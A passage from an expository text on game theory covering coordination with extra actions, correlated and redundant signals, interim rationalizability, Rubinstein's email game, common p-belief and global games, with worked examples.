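Guarnieri and colleagues conclude that the extra action makes the risk more noticeable. The payoffs also gave players a reason to play safe, because the safe choice paid 8 against the added action and the risky one paid 1. If the partner is equally likely to choose either original action, the safe and risky choices are equally good, so even a slight chance of the added action makes the safe choice better. But neither explanation fits the first round, when the groups played different games. The risky choice was, if anything, more common with three actions, though the difference was not significant. The extra action seems to have mattered only to people who could compare the two games.

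Arad, Bachi and Maltz (2023), in *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Strategies*, avoided this problem by comparing different people. In one of their examples, two bus companies each choose between an express line and a line through small towns. Both earn more if they choose different lines, but the express line earns more than the other. One company then considers a third line, through villages, with the same payoffs as the line through towns. In the experiment, 238 students played games like this with no feedback until the end. The researchers gave one of the two players an extra action that was either a copy of an existing action or dominated by one.

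In games with two equilibria, adding a copy of an action made that action more popular, counting both copies, and adding a dominated action made the action that dominated it more popular. The other players, who had no new action, moved towards the best reply to the more popular action, and pairs reached the corresponding equilibrium more often. Arad and colleagues found no such effects in games with only one equilibrium. They conclude that players use the extra action as a cue, much as people use a label that stands out, rather than simply finding a neighbouring option more attractive. The evidence is weaker for dominated actions than for copies. When the analysis includes people who chose the dominated action, its effect on the player who received it is significant only at the 10 per cent level in a one-sided test.

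The cue can take time to work. Arad and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Amaldoss, Bettman and Payne, who also gave a dominated action to one player of a coordination game. That player immediately moved towards the action that dominated it, but the partners responded only when they played repeatedly and saw the results.

An extra action can also change which equilibrium players reach in theories where they adjust over time. *Equilibrium selection in coordination games* gives an example where a strictly dominated action leads players to an equilibrium that is both worse for them and riskier than another. In the learning model of *Learning coordination through new actions* (2023), by contrast, one player of a stag hunt gains a third action that the other lacks, and can use it to bring both to the better equilibrium of the original game.

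## Signals about which project is the right one

Carla's recommendations helped Ana and Ben to match, but they contained no information about either project's value. Now suppose only one project can succeed. A and B are equally likely to be the right one, and neither player knows which it is. If both choose the right project, each gains 1. Otherwise both gain 0, even if they match on the wrong project.

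Each player has a private signal that indicates the right project 80 per cent of the time. Ana's signal is evidence about which project is right, and therefore about Ben's signal. If her signal indicates A and she expects Ben to follow his own, she should choose A, because choosing B would succeed only if her signal were wrong and his were right.

How often they succeed depends on how far their errors overlap. Let r be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two signals are always right or wrong together. Both signals are right with probability

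0.8 × 0.8 + r × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.16r.

| r | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 0.375 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

A higher r helps even though it makes neither signal more accurate. A single wrong signal ruins the project, so errors do the least damage when they occur together. By contrast, independent errors helped the jurors who voted by majority, since two jurors who were right could outvote one who was wrong.

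Better signals would help too, but independent signals must be right about 89.4 per cent of the time to do as well as identical signals that are right 80 per cent of the time. Letting Ana and Ben compare independent signals before choosing would also give them only an 80 per cent chance of both choosing the right project. When the signals agree, the project they indicate is right 94 per cent of the time, but in the 32 per cent of cases where they disagree, the players can only guess.

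### Joining only if the errors overlap

With an outside option worth 0.7, following the signals is an equilibrium only if 0.64 + 0.16r is at least 0.7, so r must be at least 0.375. If Ana could finish the project alone, an 80 per cent signal would be reason enough to start. But she also needs Ben to be right, and independent signals of the same quality are both right only 64 per cent of the time, which is not enough.

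If r is below 0.375, no reasonable belief about Ben would justify Ana joining. A player whose signal names B expects at most 0.2 from choosing A, so Ana can rule out Ben choosing A when his signal names B. When her signal names A, she therefore expects at most 0.64 + 0.16r from choosing A, reached if Ben chooses A whenever his signal names it. That is less than the outside option of 0.7, so she stays out, and Ben does too by the same reasoning.

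At r = 0.375 the two signals agree 80 per cent of the time. In the plain matching game, where a match on either project had a payoff of 1, 70 per cent agreement was enough to justify giving up a safe 0.7. The requirement is higher here because the signals sometimes agree on the wrong project.

### Two signals that are useless apart

In this example each signal is useful by itself. Ely and Pęski's *Hierarchies of Belief and Interim Rationalizability* (2006) presents a game in which neither signal alone is evidence about the state (the unknown fact that the payoffs depend on), but the two together identify it exactly.

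Ana and Ben each prepare half of a bid for a client, on either project A or project B. The state is the client's type, which is equally likely to be narrow (wanting both halves on the same project) or broad (wanting one half on each). Each player can also stay out and get 0. A player who works on a project while the other stays out loses 10.

| | Same project | Different projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow client** | 1 each | −10 each |
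| **Broad client** | −10 each | 1 each |

Suppose Carla knows whether the client is narrow or broad. She tosses a coin in private and tells Ana how it landed. If the client is narrow, she tells Ben the same result, and if the client is broad, she tells him the opposite.

| Client | Ana hears | Ben hears | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Heads | Heads | 1/4 |
| Narrow | Tails | Tails | 1/4 |
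| Broad | Heads | Tails | 1/4 |
| Broad | Tails | Heads | 1/4 |

Ana and Ben each hear heads half the time whichever client it is, so neither signal alone is evidence about the client. But anyone who knew both signals would know the client.

Suppose each player chooses A after heads and B after tails. They hear the same thing if the client is narrow and opposite things if the client is broad, so they choose the same project for a narrow client and different projects for a broad one, and gain 1 every time. Ana never learns which client they have or which project Ben has chosen, but she knows that their choices will suit the client. She would lose 10 for certain by switching projects and get 0 by staying out, so the plan is an equilibrium. The reverse plan, with B after heads and A after tails, works equally well, and both staying out is also an equilibrium.

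Without Carla, every pair of project choices suits one client and not the other. Its expected payoff is

½ × 1 + ½ × (−10) = −4.5.

If Ben stays out, Ana loses 10 by working on a project. So whatever Ben does, she expects to lose at least 4.5 from either project, and staying out is better. Staying out is therefore her only rationalizable choice, meaning the only one left after repeatedly removing choices that are not best replies to any belief that the remaining choices allow.

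A mediator who did not know the client could not help. She could make the players' choices agree or differ as often as she liked, but each pair of projects would still lose 4.5 on average. Ely and Pęski stress this point. Extra signals that only correlate the players' choices with each other never change the set of correlated equilibria. Carla's coin changes the set because it correlates the choices with the state.

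The plan needs very reliable signals. Suppose that Carla judges the client correctly with probability p. Following her signals then gives each player

p − 10 × (1 − p) = 11p − 10,

which is at least 0 only if p is at least 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If Carla is right 95 per cent of the time, each player expects 0.45. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, following her signals loses 0.1 on average and no other use of them does better, so staying out is again the only rationalizable choice. If Carla is always right but each player independently mishears her with the same probability, that probability can be at most about 4.8 per cent.

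### The same beliefs with different predictions

A belief hierarchy lists a player's belief about the facts, belief about the other player's belief, and so on without end. Without Carla, each player thinks the two clients are equally likely, is certain that the other thinks so, and so on up. Carla's coin doesn't change this, because Ana still thinks the clients are equally likely after either heads or tails, and Ben knows this whatever he has heard. The hierarchies are identical, but the players can gain 1 every time with the coin and can only stay out without it.

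This is a puzzle because game theorists use types mainly as a compact way of writing down hierarchies. John Harsanyi introduced the method in 1967–68. Mertens and Zamir, and Brandenburger and Dekel, later showed that one "universal" collection of types contains every internally consistent hierarchy exactly once. Ana after heads and Ana after tails have the same hierarchy, so the universal collection has only one type for both. Game theorists call such duplicates redundant types, but they matter in this game because merging them removes the players' only means of matching their choices to the client.

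An analyst who assumes that the universal collection is common knowledge must predict that both players stay out whenever it is common knowledge that the clients are equally likely. Ely and Pęski conclude that this assumption, which others had treated as harmless, rules out some reasonable behaviour.

They also describe a game in which no type in the universal collection can rationally choose certain options. Each player has four options. Tossing a coin to choose between two of them guarantees an average of 0. The other two give 0 if both players choose from that pair and their choices fit the state, as the projects must fit the client, and −9 otherwise. A player will choose one of these only if certain that the other's choice will fit the state. Repeating the argument for both players shows that it must also be common knowledge that the states are equally likely. The only universal type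 with that hierarchy of beliefs expects the other player's choice to be unrelated to the state, so it never chooses these options. With signals like Carla's, every type can rationally choose them.

That result depends on a tie, since the two options never give a higher payoff than the coin toss, and lowering their payoffs slightly would eliminate the result. The game with the client avoids this weakness because following Carla's signals gives a payoff 1 higher than staying out.

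Predictions can also change abruptly while beliefs change smoothly. Suppose Carla shows each player a dial reading instead of telling them how a coin landed. Ana sees either t or −t, and Ben sees a reading of the same size, with the same sign if the client is narrow and the opposite sign if the client is broad. However small t is, they can use the signs to gain 1 every time. When t is 0, the readings have no sign, and both players must stay out. Ely and Pęski use a structure of this kind to show that the set of rationalizable choices can change abruptly even when beliefs vary continuously with types.

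### A gamble against a safe 3/5

In the game with the client, coordination needed almost perfect signals. *Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007) presents a game in which much weaker signals are enough. There are two equally likely states, and neither player knows which is true. Ben chooses Left or Right and gets 0 whatever happens. Ana can take a safe 3/5 or a gamble that pays 1 if Ben's choice fits the state and 0 otherwise.

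| | Ben chooses Left | Ben chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana gambles, state 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Ana gambles, state 2** | 0 | 1 |
| **Ana plays safe, either state** | 3/5 | 3/5 |

If neither player has a signal, Ben's choice matches the state half the time. The gamble then has an expected payoff of 1/2, so Ana should take the safe payoff of 3/5.

Now each player gets a label, heads or tails. The labels are the same two thirds of the time in state 1 and one third of the time in state 2. As before, one label alone gives no evidence about the state, but the two together point to the true state with probability 2/3. Suppose Ana has heads and thinks Ben will go Left after heads and Right after tails. She wins if the state is 1 and Ben has heads, or if the state is 2 and he has tails. Each of these has probability 1/3, so she expects 2/3 from the gamble and prefers it to the safe 3/5.

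Ben gets 0 from either choice, so both are best replies for him. He has no reason to go by his label, but Ana may reasonably believe that he does. A choice is rationalizable if a sensible player could hold a belief that supports it, whether or not that belief is accurate.

If Ana has tails, the same belief about Ben gives her only 1/3 from the gamble. She will gamble if she instead believes that he goes Right after heads and Left after tails. So the gamble is rationalizable after either label, but each label requires a different belief about Ben. If Ana had to settle on one belief before seeing her label, she would not gamble after both labels, because doing so wins only half the time against any fixed plan of Ben's.

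An interim analysis considers players after they have received their private information and lets each type hold its own beliefs. Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues (2011), in *Interactive Epistemology and Solution Concepts for Games with Asymmetric Information*, find it disturbing that predictions can depend on whether the analysis starts before or after the signals, because maximising one's average payoff beforehand amounts to maximising it after each signal. They trace the discrepancy to assumptions about independence. If each player may believe that the other's choice is correlated with the state, the interim analysis and a suitable analysis from before the signals give the same predictions.

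### Independent and correlated forecasts

Dekel and colleagues define two versions of interim rationalizability using the same procedure. At the start, every choice is open to every type. In each round, every type drops the choices that are not best replies to any forecast it may still hold. A forecast is a joint probability distribution over the other player's type, the state and the other player's choice. It must match the type's beliefs about the other player's type and the state, and it may give positive probability only to choices that the other player's type has not yet dropped. The choices that survive every round are rationalizable.

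The two versions differ in the forecasts they permit. Write π for a player's belief about the other's type and the state, and σ for the player's guess about how the other chooses. Interim independent rationalizability permits only forecasts of the form

π(type, state) × σ(choice, given type).

Interim correlated rationalizability also permits the other's choice to vary with the state for a given type:

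π(type, state) × σ(choice, given type and state).

In the game with the client and no signals, Ana expects to lose at least 4.5 from any project if she forecasts Ben's choice as independent of the client's type. With a correlated forecast, she may believe that Ben chooses A if the client is narrow and B if the client is broad, even though he does not know the client's type. She would then choose A and expect to gain 1.

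| Game | Signals | Independent version permits | Correlated version permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | None | Staying out | Every choice |
| Client | Carla's coin | Every choice | Every choice |
| Gamble against 3/5 | None | Playing safe | Both choices |
| Gamble against 3/5 | Labels | Both choices | Both choices |
| One right project, outside option 0.7 | None | Staying out | Staying out |

The last row differs because correlated forecasts do not always raise the payoff a player can hope for. When only one project can succeed and Ana has no signal, she chooses the right one half the time at best, so even if she believes that Ben will always find it, she expects only 1/2 from joining, which is less than 0.7. In the other two games, whether her choice is right depends on Ben's choice as well as the state.

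Dekel and colleagues prove that two types with the same belief hierarchy have the same surviving choices under the correlated version, whatever type spaces they come from. In the first round, a player may think that the other's choice varies with the state in any way, so the surviving choices depend only on the player's own belief about the state. In the second round they depend only on beliefs about the other's belief about the state, and so on up the hierarchy. Adding redundant types makes no difference, because a player may already believe in any correlation that the extra types could produce.

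The correlated version also needs fewer assumptions. Dekel and colleagues prove that it describes what players can do if it is common certainty that they are rational and that the given types describe their beliefs about the state. The independent version requires these assumptions plus common certainty that each player believes the other's choice is linked to the state only through the other's type.

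### What a player may believe about the other

The main dispute is whether Ana can sensibly think that Ben's choice is correlated with the state while also thinking that he has no information about it. Dekel and colleagues reply that she does not know what determines his choice, so her uncertainty about his choice need not be independent of her uncertainty about the state. Aumann had similarly argued that in three-player games, what one player expects of a second may depend on what the first expects of the third, even if the other two act separately. Dekel and colleagues extend this argument by treating nature as another player.

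Their betting game shows the drawback of this freedom. Two players each choose whether to bet, and the two states are equally likely. Betting costs 1 whether or not the other player bets. If both bet, one player also pays the other 3, and the state determines who pays. Together they lose 2 whenever both bet, yet betting is rationalizable for each of them in the correlated version. Ana may believe that Ben will bet only in the state where she would win, so she expects ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5 from betting. Ben may reason the same way about her. In the independent version without signals, betting loses 1 on average whatever the other player does, so neither bets.

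Battigalli and colleagues add redundant types, which are labels like Carla's coin, to the betting game, with a common prior, meaning that both players start from the same probabilities. Betting then becomes rationalizable even in the independent version. Each player can think that the other will bet at the wrong time because of their label. But they cannot both be right, since the bets lose money in total. This behaviour therefore could not be an equilibrium, unlike the plan based on Carla's coin in the game with the client.

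A compromise would let a player believe that the other players' choices are correlated with each other but not with the state. Dekel and colleagues object that its predictions change when a bystander joins the game. Suppose a third person knows the state but cannot affect anyone's payoff. Ana may then believe that Ben's choice is correlated with the bystander's, and the bystander's with the state, so betting becomes rationalizable again. Anyone using this compromise would have to list every bystander who might know something about the state.

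Dekel and colleagues also identify three cases in which the two versions agree. The first is games with strategic complementarities, where a higher action by one player makes a higher action more attractive to the other. The second is two-player games where each player knows their own payoffs and these do not depend on the other's information. The third is any game where the correlated version leaves only one outcome.

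### Beliefs about what one would learn

Ely and Pęski keep independent forecasts and add to the hierarchy the information required to make them, which is what a player would come to believe about the state on learning the other player's type. Without signals, Ana is certain that learning Ben's type would leave her at even odds. With Carla's coin, she gives probability 1/2 to becoming certain that the client is narrow and 1/2 to becoming certain that the client is broad. If Carla is right with probability p, Ana expects that learning Ben's type would lead her to assign the narrow client a probability of either p or 1 − p.

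These probabilities are the first level of what Ely and Pęski call a Δ-hierarchy. At the next level, a player has beliefs about the other's first level together with their own conditional belief about the state, and the levels continue without end. Ely and Pęski prove that two types have the same choices under the independent version of rationalizability in every game exactly when they have the same Δ-hierarchy.

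Ana has the same Δ-hierarchy after heads as after tails, so the same choices are rationalizable for her in both cases. Her Δ-hierarchy is different without a coin. To predict her behaviour, an analyst therefore doesn't need to know whether she heard heads or tails, only that she heard something that would identify the client if combined with what Ben heard.

*Interim partially correlated rationalizability* (Tang, 2010) extends this to games with more than two players, where the others' choices may be correlated with each other given their types. Tang connects the two versions of rationalizability with an older disagreement about method. In Harsanyi's approach, a player's choice depends on that player's type, so other players may not assign it probabilities that depend directly on the state. In Aumann's, a player may assign probabilities to anything unknown, including the other's choice. Ordinary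 hierarchies are enough for Aumann's approach, but Tang argues that Harsanyi's also requires the analyst to know whether the types include everything that might link the players' choices to the state, which ordinary hierarchies cannot show.

### Whether the signals belong in the description of the game

Liu (2009), in *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information*, argues that redundant types are a sign that the analyst has left something out. Under a mild condition, any description with redundant types is equivalent to one without them in which the players are uncertain about more things. In the game with the client, the missing item is Carla's coin. Once the analyst adds it to the list of unknowns, Ana has different hierarchies after heads and after tails, because her beliefs about the coin differ. Liu advises using a description without redundant types unless one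 suspects that the list of unknowns is incomplete.

Liu (2015), in *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information*, shows that every description of the players' information splits in exactly one way into a description without redundant types and a correlating device that is "individually uninformative". For example, the game with Carla's coin splits into the game without signals and the coin. An analyst can then study what the players know about the state separately from how the device lets them coordinate.

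Battigalli and colleagues reach a compatible view. They treat a redundant type as private information that has no effect on payoffs but that the other player thinks is correlated with the state. They want to state every assumption in terms of things the players could name, such as states, information and choices. If two types are the same in all these respects, nothing explains why they should behave differently. Battigalli and colleagues can fully characterise the independent version only when there are no such duplicates.

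In *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, Françoise Forges and Indrajit Ray (2024) place less weight on the division between information about the game and information that only helps players coordinate. They describe two ways to extend correlated equilibrium to games with an unknown state. The first keeps Harsanyi's types as given and adds correlating signals. The second gives up what they call the "fragile distinction" between the two kinds of information, because Aumann's original framework seems rich enough to hold both. An analyst who takes the second approach asks what could happen in equilibrium under some private information that the players might have.

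Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed this into the Bayes correlated equilibrium. A mediator who knows the state privately recommends a choice to each player, and each player wants to obey if the other does. Forges and Ray explain that the mediator can stand for any information the players might have. In the game with the client, Carla's coin is one such mediator, so gaining 1 every time is a possible outcome even if the analyst has no evidence that Carla exists. *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness* (Bergemann and Morris, 2017) classifies four solution concepts by the extra signals they allow and by whether the players start from a common prior.

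| Extra signals | Without a common prior | With a common prior |
|---|---|---|
| **May be informative about the state** | Belief-free rationalizability | Bayes correlated equilibrium |
| **May only coordinate** | Interim correlated rationalizability | Belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium |

Carla's coin is a signal that only coordinates, because neither player learns anything about the state from it. In the game with one right project and an outside option worth 0.7, such a signal cannot make joining worthwhile if the players start with no information, because neither would ever have more than an even chance of choosing correctly. A signal that identified the right project to both players would let each gain 1.

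Correlated equilibrium can be extended to games with incomplete information in many ways, and it is hard to say which is the natural one. Forges (2006), in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited*, returned to the question because of a mistake in an earlier paper that had set out five "legitimate" definitions. *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games* counts 14 or 15 classes of correlated equilibrium outcomes when players have private information about the game, and three classes of equilibrium outcomes when they do not. Forges (2023), in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*, briefly surveys the extensions that others have proposed.

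Liu's advice is better when the analyst can find out what the players observe. If there is no Carla, and nothing else connects Ben's choice with the client, then two players who act on a belief in such a connection will lose 4.5 each on average. The wider approach is better when the analyst cannot rule out hidden signals, because a prediction based on the short list of unknowns may then be badly wrong. But the wider approach can be too cautious to be useful. In the game with the client, the correlated version predicts nothing because it permits every choice.

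### Which signals are better

In the game with one right project, identical signals were better than independent ones of the same accuracy. This does not hold for all games, even among those with common payoffs. Suppose that there is no outside option, and that two players who match on the wrong project each lose x. If both follow their signals, each expects

0.64 + 0.16r − x × (0.04 + 0.16r).

A higher r now raises the probabilities of joint success and joint failure by the same amount, so it helps if x is below 1 and hurts if x is above 1. When x is 3, each player's expected payoff is 0.52 with independent signals and 0.20 with identical ones, and no other way of using the identical signals yields more than 0.20.

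*Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) compares information structures, which are rules that produce the players' signals in each state. One structure is better than another if, in every game where the players have common interests, the highest payoff they can reach with it is at least as high. The highest payoff is a sensible measure because the best joint plan is an equilibrium when payoffs are common. By this test, neither the independent nor the identical 80 per cent signals are better than the other.

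Their conditions use maps that translate the signals of one structure, with some randomness, into the signals of another. For example, players with independent signals that are right 80 per cent of the time can each reverse their own signal with probability 1/6. The resulting signals are independent and right 70 per cent of the time, so the players can follow any plan designed for 70 per cent signals. The 80 per cent signals are therefore at least as good in every game with common interests. Similarly, players with Carla's coin can ignore it and act as if they had no signals, but players without signals cannot produce a coin that depends on the client.

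The ranking can depend on what help the players have besides their signals. Lehrer and colleagues make the comparison under Nash equilibrium, two forms of correlated equilibrium and the belief-invariant Bayesian solution. These solution concepts differ in how much communication they allow between the players. Under the belief-invariant Bayesian solution, a mediator can base recommendations on both players' signals, as long as neither player learns anything about the other's signal from them.

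Such a mediator can make a large difference. Suppose that Ana and Ben each toss a coin in private. They gain 1 if they choose the same project, unless both coins land heads, in which case they gain 1 only if they choose different projects. On their own, they can win at most three quarters of the time, for example by both always choosing A. A coordinating signal that does not depend on the tosses cannot improve on this, because it only mixes plans that each win at most that often.

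Now let Carla see both coins. She picks A or B at random and recommends it to Ana. She recommends the same project to Ben unless both coins landed heads, in which case she recommends the other project to him. The players win every time. Each hears A or B with equal chance whatever the other's coin shows, so neither learns how the other's coin landed.

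## Signals about whether a project is worth joining

Players often know which project is on offer but not whether it is worth joining. Suppose Ana and Ben have one joint project. Each gets t if both join, a player who joins alone gets 0, and a player who stays out gets s. If both know t and t is greater than s, this is the stag hunt again, with one equilibrium in which both join and another in which both stay out.

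Now suppose each player has only a private signal about t. A player with a good signal has to consider what the other player saw, and what the other player thinks she saw. So two people whose signals agree almost perfectly may stay out of a project that both know to be good.

### Rubinstein's email game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives the classic example, which is presented here with simpler payoffs. The project is equally likely to be good (t = 1) or worthless (t = 0), and s is 0.7. Only Ana learns which it is. If it is good, her computer automatically sends a message to Ben's. His computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses each message with probability 0.01, and the exchange ends at the first loss. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent.

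1. If Ana's computer sent nothing, the project is worthless, so she stays out.
2. If Ben's computer sent nothing, either the project is worthless or the network lost Ana's first message. The first is about 99 per cent likely, so he stays out.
3. If Ana's computer sent one message, she knows that the project is good. But either the network lost her message or it lost Ben's confirmation. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, because the second can happen only if her message arrived. If it was lost, Ben stays out. She therefore gives him at most a 49.75 per cent chance of joining, and she needs 70 per cent, so she stays out.
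4. If Ben's computer sent one message, either the network lost it or it lost Ana's reply. Again the first has probability 50.25 per cent, and in that case Ana stays out, as step 3 showed. So Ben stays out too.

The same reasoning applies to two or more messages. On average the network delivers 99 messages before it loses one, and the two players' counts never differ by more than one. Yet staying out is the only rationalizable choice for both, whatever their counts. They earn 0.7 each. If Ana had learned about the good project in front of Ben, they could have joined and earned 1.

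The argument works only if s is above 0.4975. If s is 0.4, there is an equilibrium in which Ana joins whenever the project is good and Ben joins whenever he has received a message. In Ana's worst case, she has sent one message and received no reply, but she still has a 49.75 per cent chance of a match, which is enough for her to join.

The result also depends on the endless confirmations. If Ben's computer never replied, Ana would think her message had arrived with probability 0.99. She would be willing to join if she expected Ben to join on receiving it, and he would be willing to join on receiving it if he expected her to join. They would then both join 99 per cent of good projects. The confirmations do harm because a player who does not receive one has a specific reason to doubt that the other will join.

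*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* replaces the chain with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose the mediator, Carla, learns that the project is good and writes to each player separately, and the network loses each message with probability 0.01. A player who hears from her believes there is a 99 per cent chance that the other has heard too, and joins. In this example, the plan works as long as the network loses no more than 30 per cent of the messages.

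### How to measure nearness to common knowledge

The number of levels of knowledge is a poor guide to what the players will do. After a hundred messages, Ana knows that the project is good, knows that Ben knows it, and so on through about a hundred levels, so by that measure the players are very close to common knowledge. Yet Carla's two messages lead to far better results with far fewer levels.

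In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a probability-based measure, which Oyama (2015) explains in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*. A fact is common p-belief if both players give it probability at least p, both give probability at least p to the other doing so, and so on indefinitely. When p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

Common p-belief has an equivalent definition that avoids checking infinitely many levels of belief. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, both players give it probability at least p. A fact is common p-belief when a p-evident event that guarantees the fact has happened.

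When Carla writes to both players, a player who hears from her assigns probability 0.99 to the other having heard too, so the event "both heard from her" is 0.99-evident. The project is always good when this event happens, so it is then common 0.99-belief that the project is good.

In the email game, no event that guarantees a good project is p-evident, even for p equal to one half. In any collection of message counts that guarantees a good project, the player with the lowest count thinks it more likely than not that the other is one step behind, and so outside the collection. That player therefore gives the event a probability below one half, so it cannot be 0.5-evident.

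Common p-belief applies directly to the joining game because a player should join if the other joins with probability at least s/t, which is 0.7 here. Joining after hearing from Carla, for example, is an equilibrium if the signals on which the players join guarantee a good project and form a p-evident event with p = s/t. Oyama also gives a general result for strict equilibria, in which each player would lose by deviating alone. If the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief for p close to 1, the game with private signals has an equilibrium in which the players almost always act as they would in the strict equilibrium with commonly known payoffs.

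The players can at best coordinate almost always, because perfect coordination requires common knowledge, as Morris and Shin (1996) report in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*. In about 2 per cent of good projects, only one player hears from Carla, and one of the two then joins alone.

### An experiment with shared knowledge

Rubinstein did not test his game on people, but Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet tested one with a similar structure on 802 people in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020). Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, at times between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and chooses between the canteen and the office. They do best if both go to the canteen before 9:00 and slightly less well if both go to their offices. If they choose differently, or if anyone goes to the canteen at 9:00 or later, they do very badly.

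A person who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but the colleague may be arriving at 9:00. A person who arrives at 8:40 knows that both have time, but the colleague may be arriving at 8:50 and unable to rule out that the other will arrive at 9:00. Each ten minutes adds one level of shared knowledge, but no arrival time is early enough to make it common knowledge that both have time. Bolander and colleagues prove that only always going to the office rules out a mismatch. Any plan to go to the canteen up to some cutoff time fails for the two arrival pairs that straddle the cutoff, which is one pair in six. An earlier cutoff only moves the mismatch to earlier pairs.

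The main group of 680 online workers played up to ten rounds in pairs. Each started with a $10 bonus and lost some of it every round. A player who was confident of a match lost one cent if both players chose the canteen, two cents if both chose the office, and $9.21 if their choices differed. Two players who always chose the office with full confidence would each have kept $9.80.

The online workers kept 2.36 on average, and only 46 of 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with money left. About 90 per cent of players chose the canteen at 8:40, but only about half did at 8:50. When both players in a pair arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 80 per cent of the time. When one arrived at 8:50, almost half of the pairs mismatched. These rates barely changed with practice. Two groups totalling 122 students played up to 30 rounds without money at stake and behaved similarly.

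Players were asked afterwards to name a time at which going to the canteen would be safe if they had agreed on it in advance. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4 per cent gave the correct answer, that there is no such time. Most players (89 per cent) also thought that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that both had time to go. Bolander and colleagues conclude that people mistake a few levels of shared knowledge for common knowledge, but note that players may have used the term in its looser everyday sense.

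The answers about safe times are good evidence for this conclusion. The choices are weaker evidence, because the office in this game is not an outside option. Going there alone is as bad as going to the canteen alone, so each player does best by doing what the colleague is more likely to do. If a player arrived at 8:40, the colleague had arrived at either 8:30 or 8:50. Colleagues who arrived at 8:30 almost certainly went to the canteen, and those who arrived at 8:50 went about half the time, so the canteen was the better choice at 8:40. A single player who understood the proof and always chose the office would have mismatched with most early colleagues. The pairs needed to change their habits together, but had no way to do so.

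### The cutoff at twice the safe payoff

The email game has only two values of t, and one player learns which is true. In a global game, t can take any value and each player observes it with a small error. Carlsson and van Damme introduced global games in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993).

Suppose t could be anything in a wide range, with no value more likely than another, which statisticians call a diffuse prior. Each player sees a reading equal to t plus a small error, and the two errors are independent. Suppose both players join if their reading is above a cutoff k. A player whose reading is exactly k has no reason to think that the other's reading is higher rather than lower, so she gives even odds that the other joins. The project is worth about k, so she expects about k/2 from joining. At the cutoff she must be indifferent between joining and staying out, so

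k/2 = s, that is, k = 2s.

The approximation improves as the errors shrink. If each error is equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε, the exact cutoff is 2s − ε/3. With s at 0.7 and errors of up to 0.01, the cutoff is about 1.397.

Both players do better by joining together whenever the project's value, t, is above 0.7, but they join only when it is above about 1.4. If t is 1.3, each can be sure that it lies between 1.28 and 1.32, but both stay out and get 0.7. If both saw t exactly, joining together would be an equilibrium. With private signals, a player close to the cutoff knows almost exactly what the project is worth, but not whether the other player's signal is above or below the cutoff. Smaller signal errors do not remove this uncertainty.

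The 2s rule is the stag hunt's test for risk dominance, s > v/2, with t in place of v. Carlsson and van Damme prove that in two-player games with two actions each, repeated removal of dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero. The prior need not be diffuse, because any smooth prior is almost flat over a range as narrow as the errors.

Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, describe the noisy readings as mostly an indirect way of making players unsure what others will do. Uniqueness can be derived directly from players' beliefs about whether others saw higher or lower readings. With two players, each must think the other is equally likely to have seen a higher or a lower reading, as in the derivation above. Stephen Morris, Hyun Song Shin and Muhamet Yildiz established such a result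 in 2016 for finitely many players, and Balbus and colleagues extend it to very large populations.

The cutoff also changes if there is a second project. In Vonnák's *Multidimensional global games and some applications* (2018), a large population chooses between two risky options and a safe one, and each person has a noisy signal about both risky options. The signal a person needs to join one risky option depends on their signal about the other, because nobody can join both. Vonnák finds that a second risky option weakens coordination and that merging the two restores it. In one application, traders would abandon the dollar if there were one new currency, but not if there were two.

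The same thing would happen to Ana and Ben, because Ana would also have to guess which project Ben would join. If A and B looked equally good to her, she would need A to be worth more than 2s to join it.

### What high values have to do

The derivation found an equilibrium cutoff but did not show that there are no other equilibria. Ruling them out requires that staying out is best at some low values, and joining is best at some high values, whatever the other player does.

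A player who is sure that the project's value t is below 0.7 stays out. A player with a slightly higher reading of t thinks the other player's reading is about equally likely to be lower or higher than hers, so she expects about half of 0.7 from joining and also stays out. Each step of this reasoning extends the range of readings at which players stay out, by no more than the largest possible gap between two readings. The range stops growing at 2s, where s is the payoff from staying out, because a half chance of a match then makes joining worthwhile.

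The argument for high values also assumes that when t is above 5, one person can finish the project alone and still get t. A player whose reading is safely above 5 then joins whatever she expects the other to do. A player with a reading just below that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to join, so she expects at least about 2.5 from joining and joins too. The same reasoning applies to successively lower readings until it also stops at 2s. Players therefore join when their reading is above 2s and stay out when it is below.

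Without this assumption, a lone joiner gets 0 however large t is, so the argument that starts from high readings cannot begin. If Ben never joins, Ana should never join, even with a reading of 1,000. Always staying out is therefore still an equilibrium, as is the cutoff at 2s, and small errors rule out only the equilibria in which players join below 2s. How realistic the assumption is depends on the project. A firm may profit from a very good technology that nobody else adopts, but two people who each hold half of a key cannot open a door alone, however valuable the contents are.

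### Staying out when the signal is best

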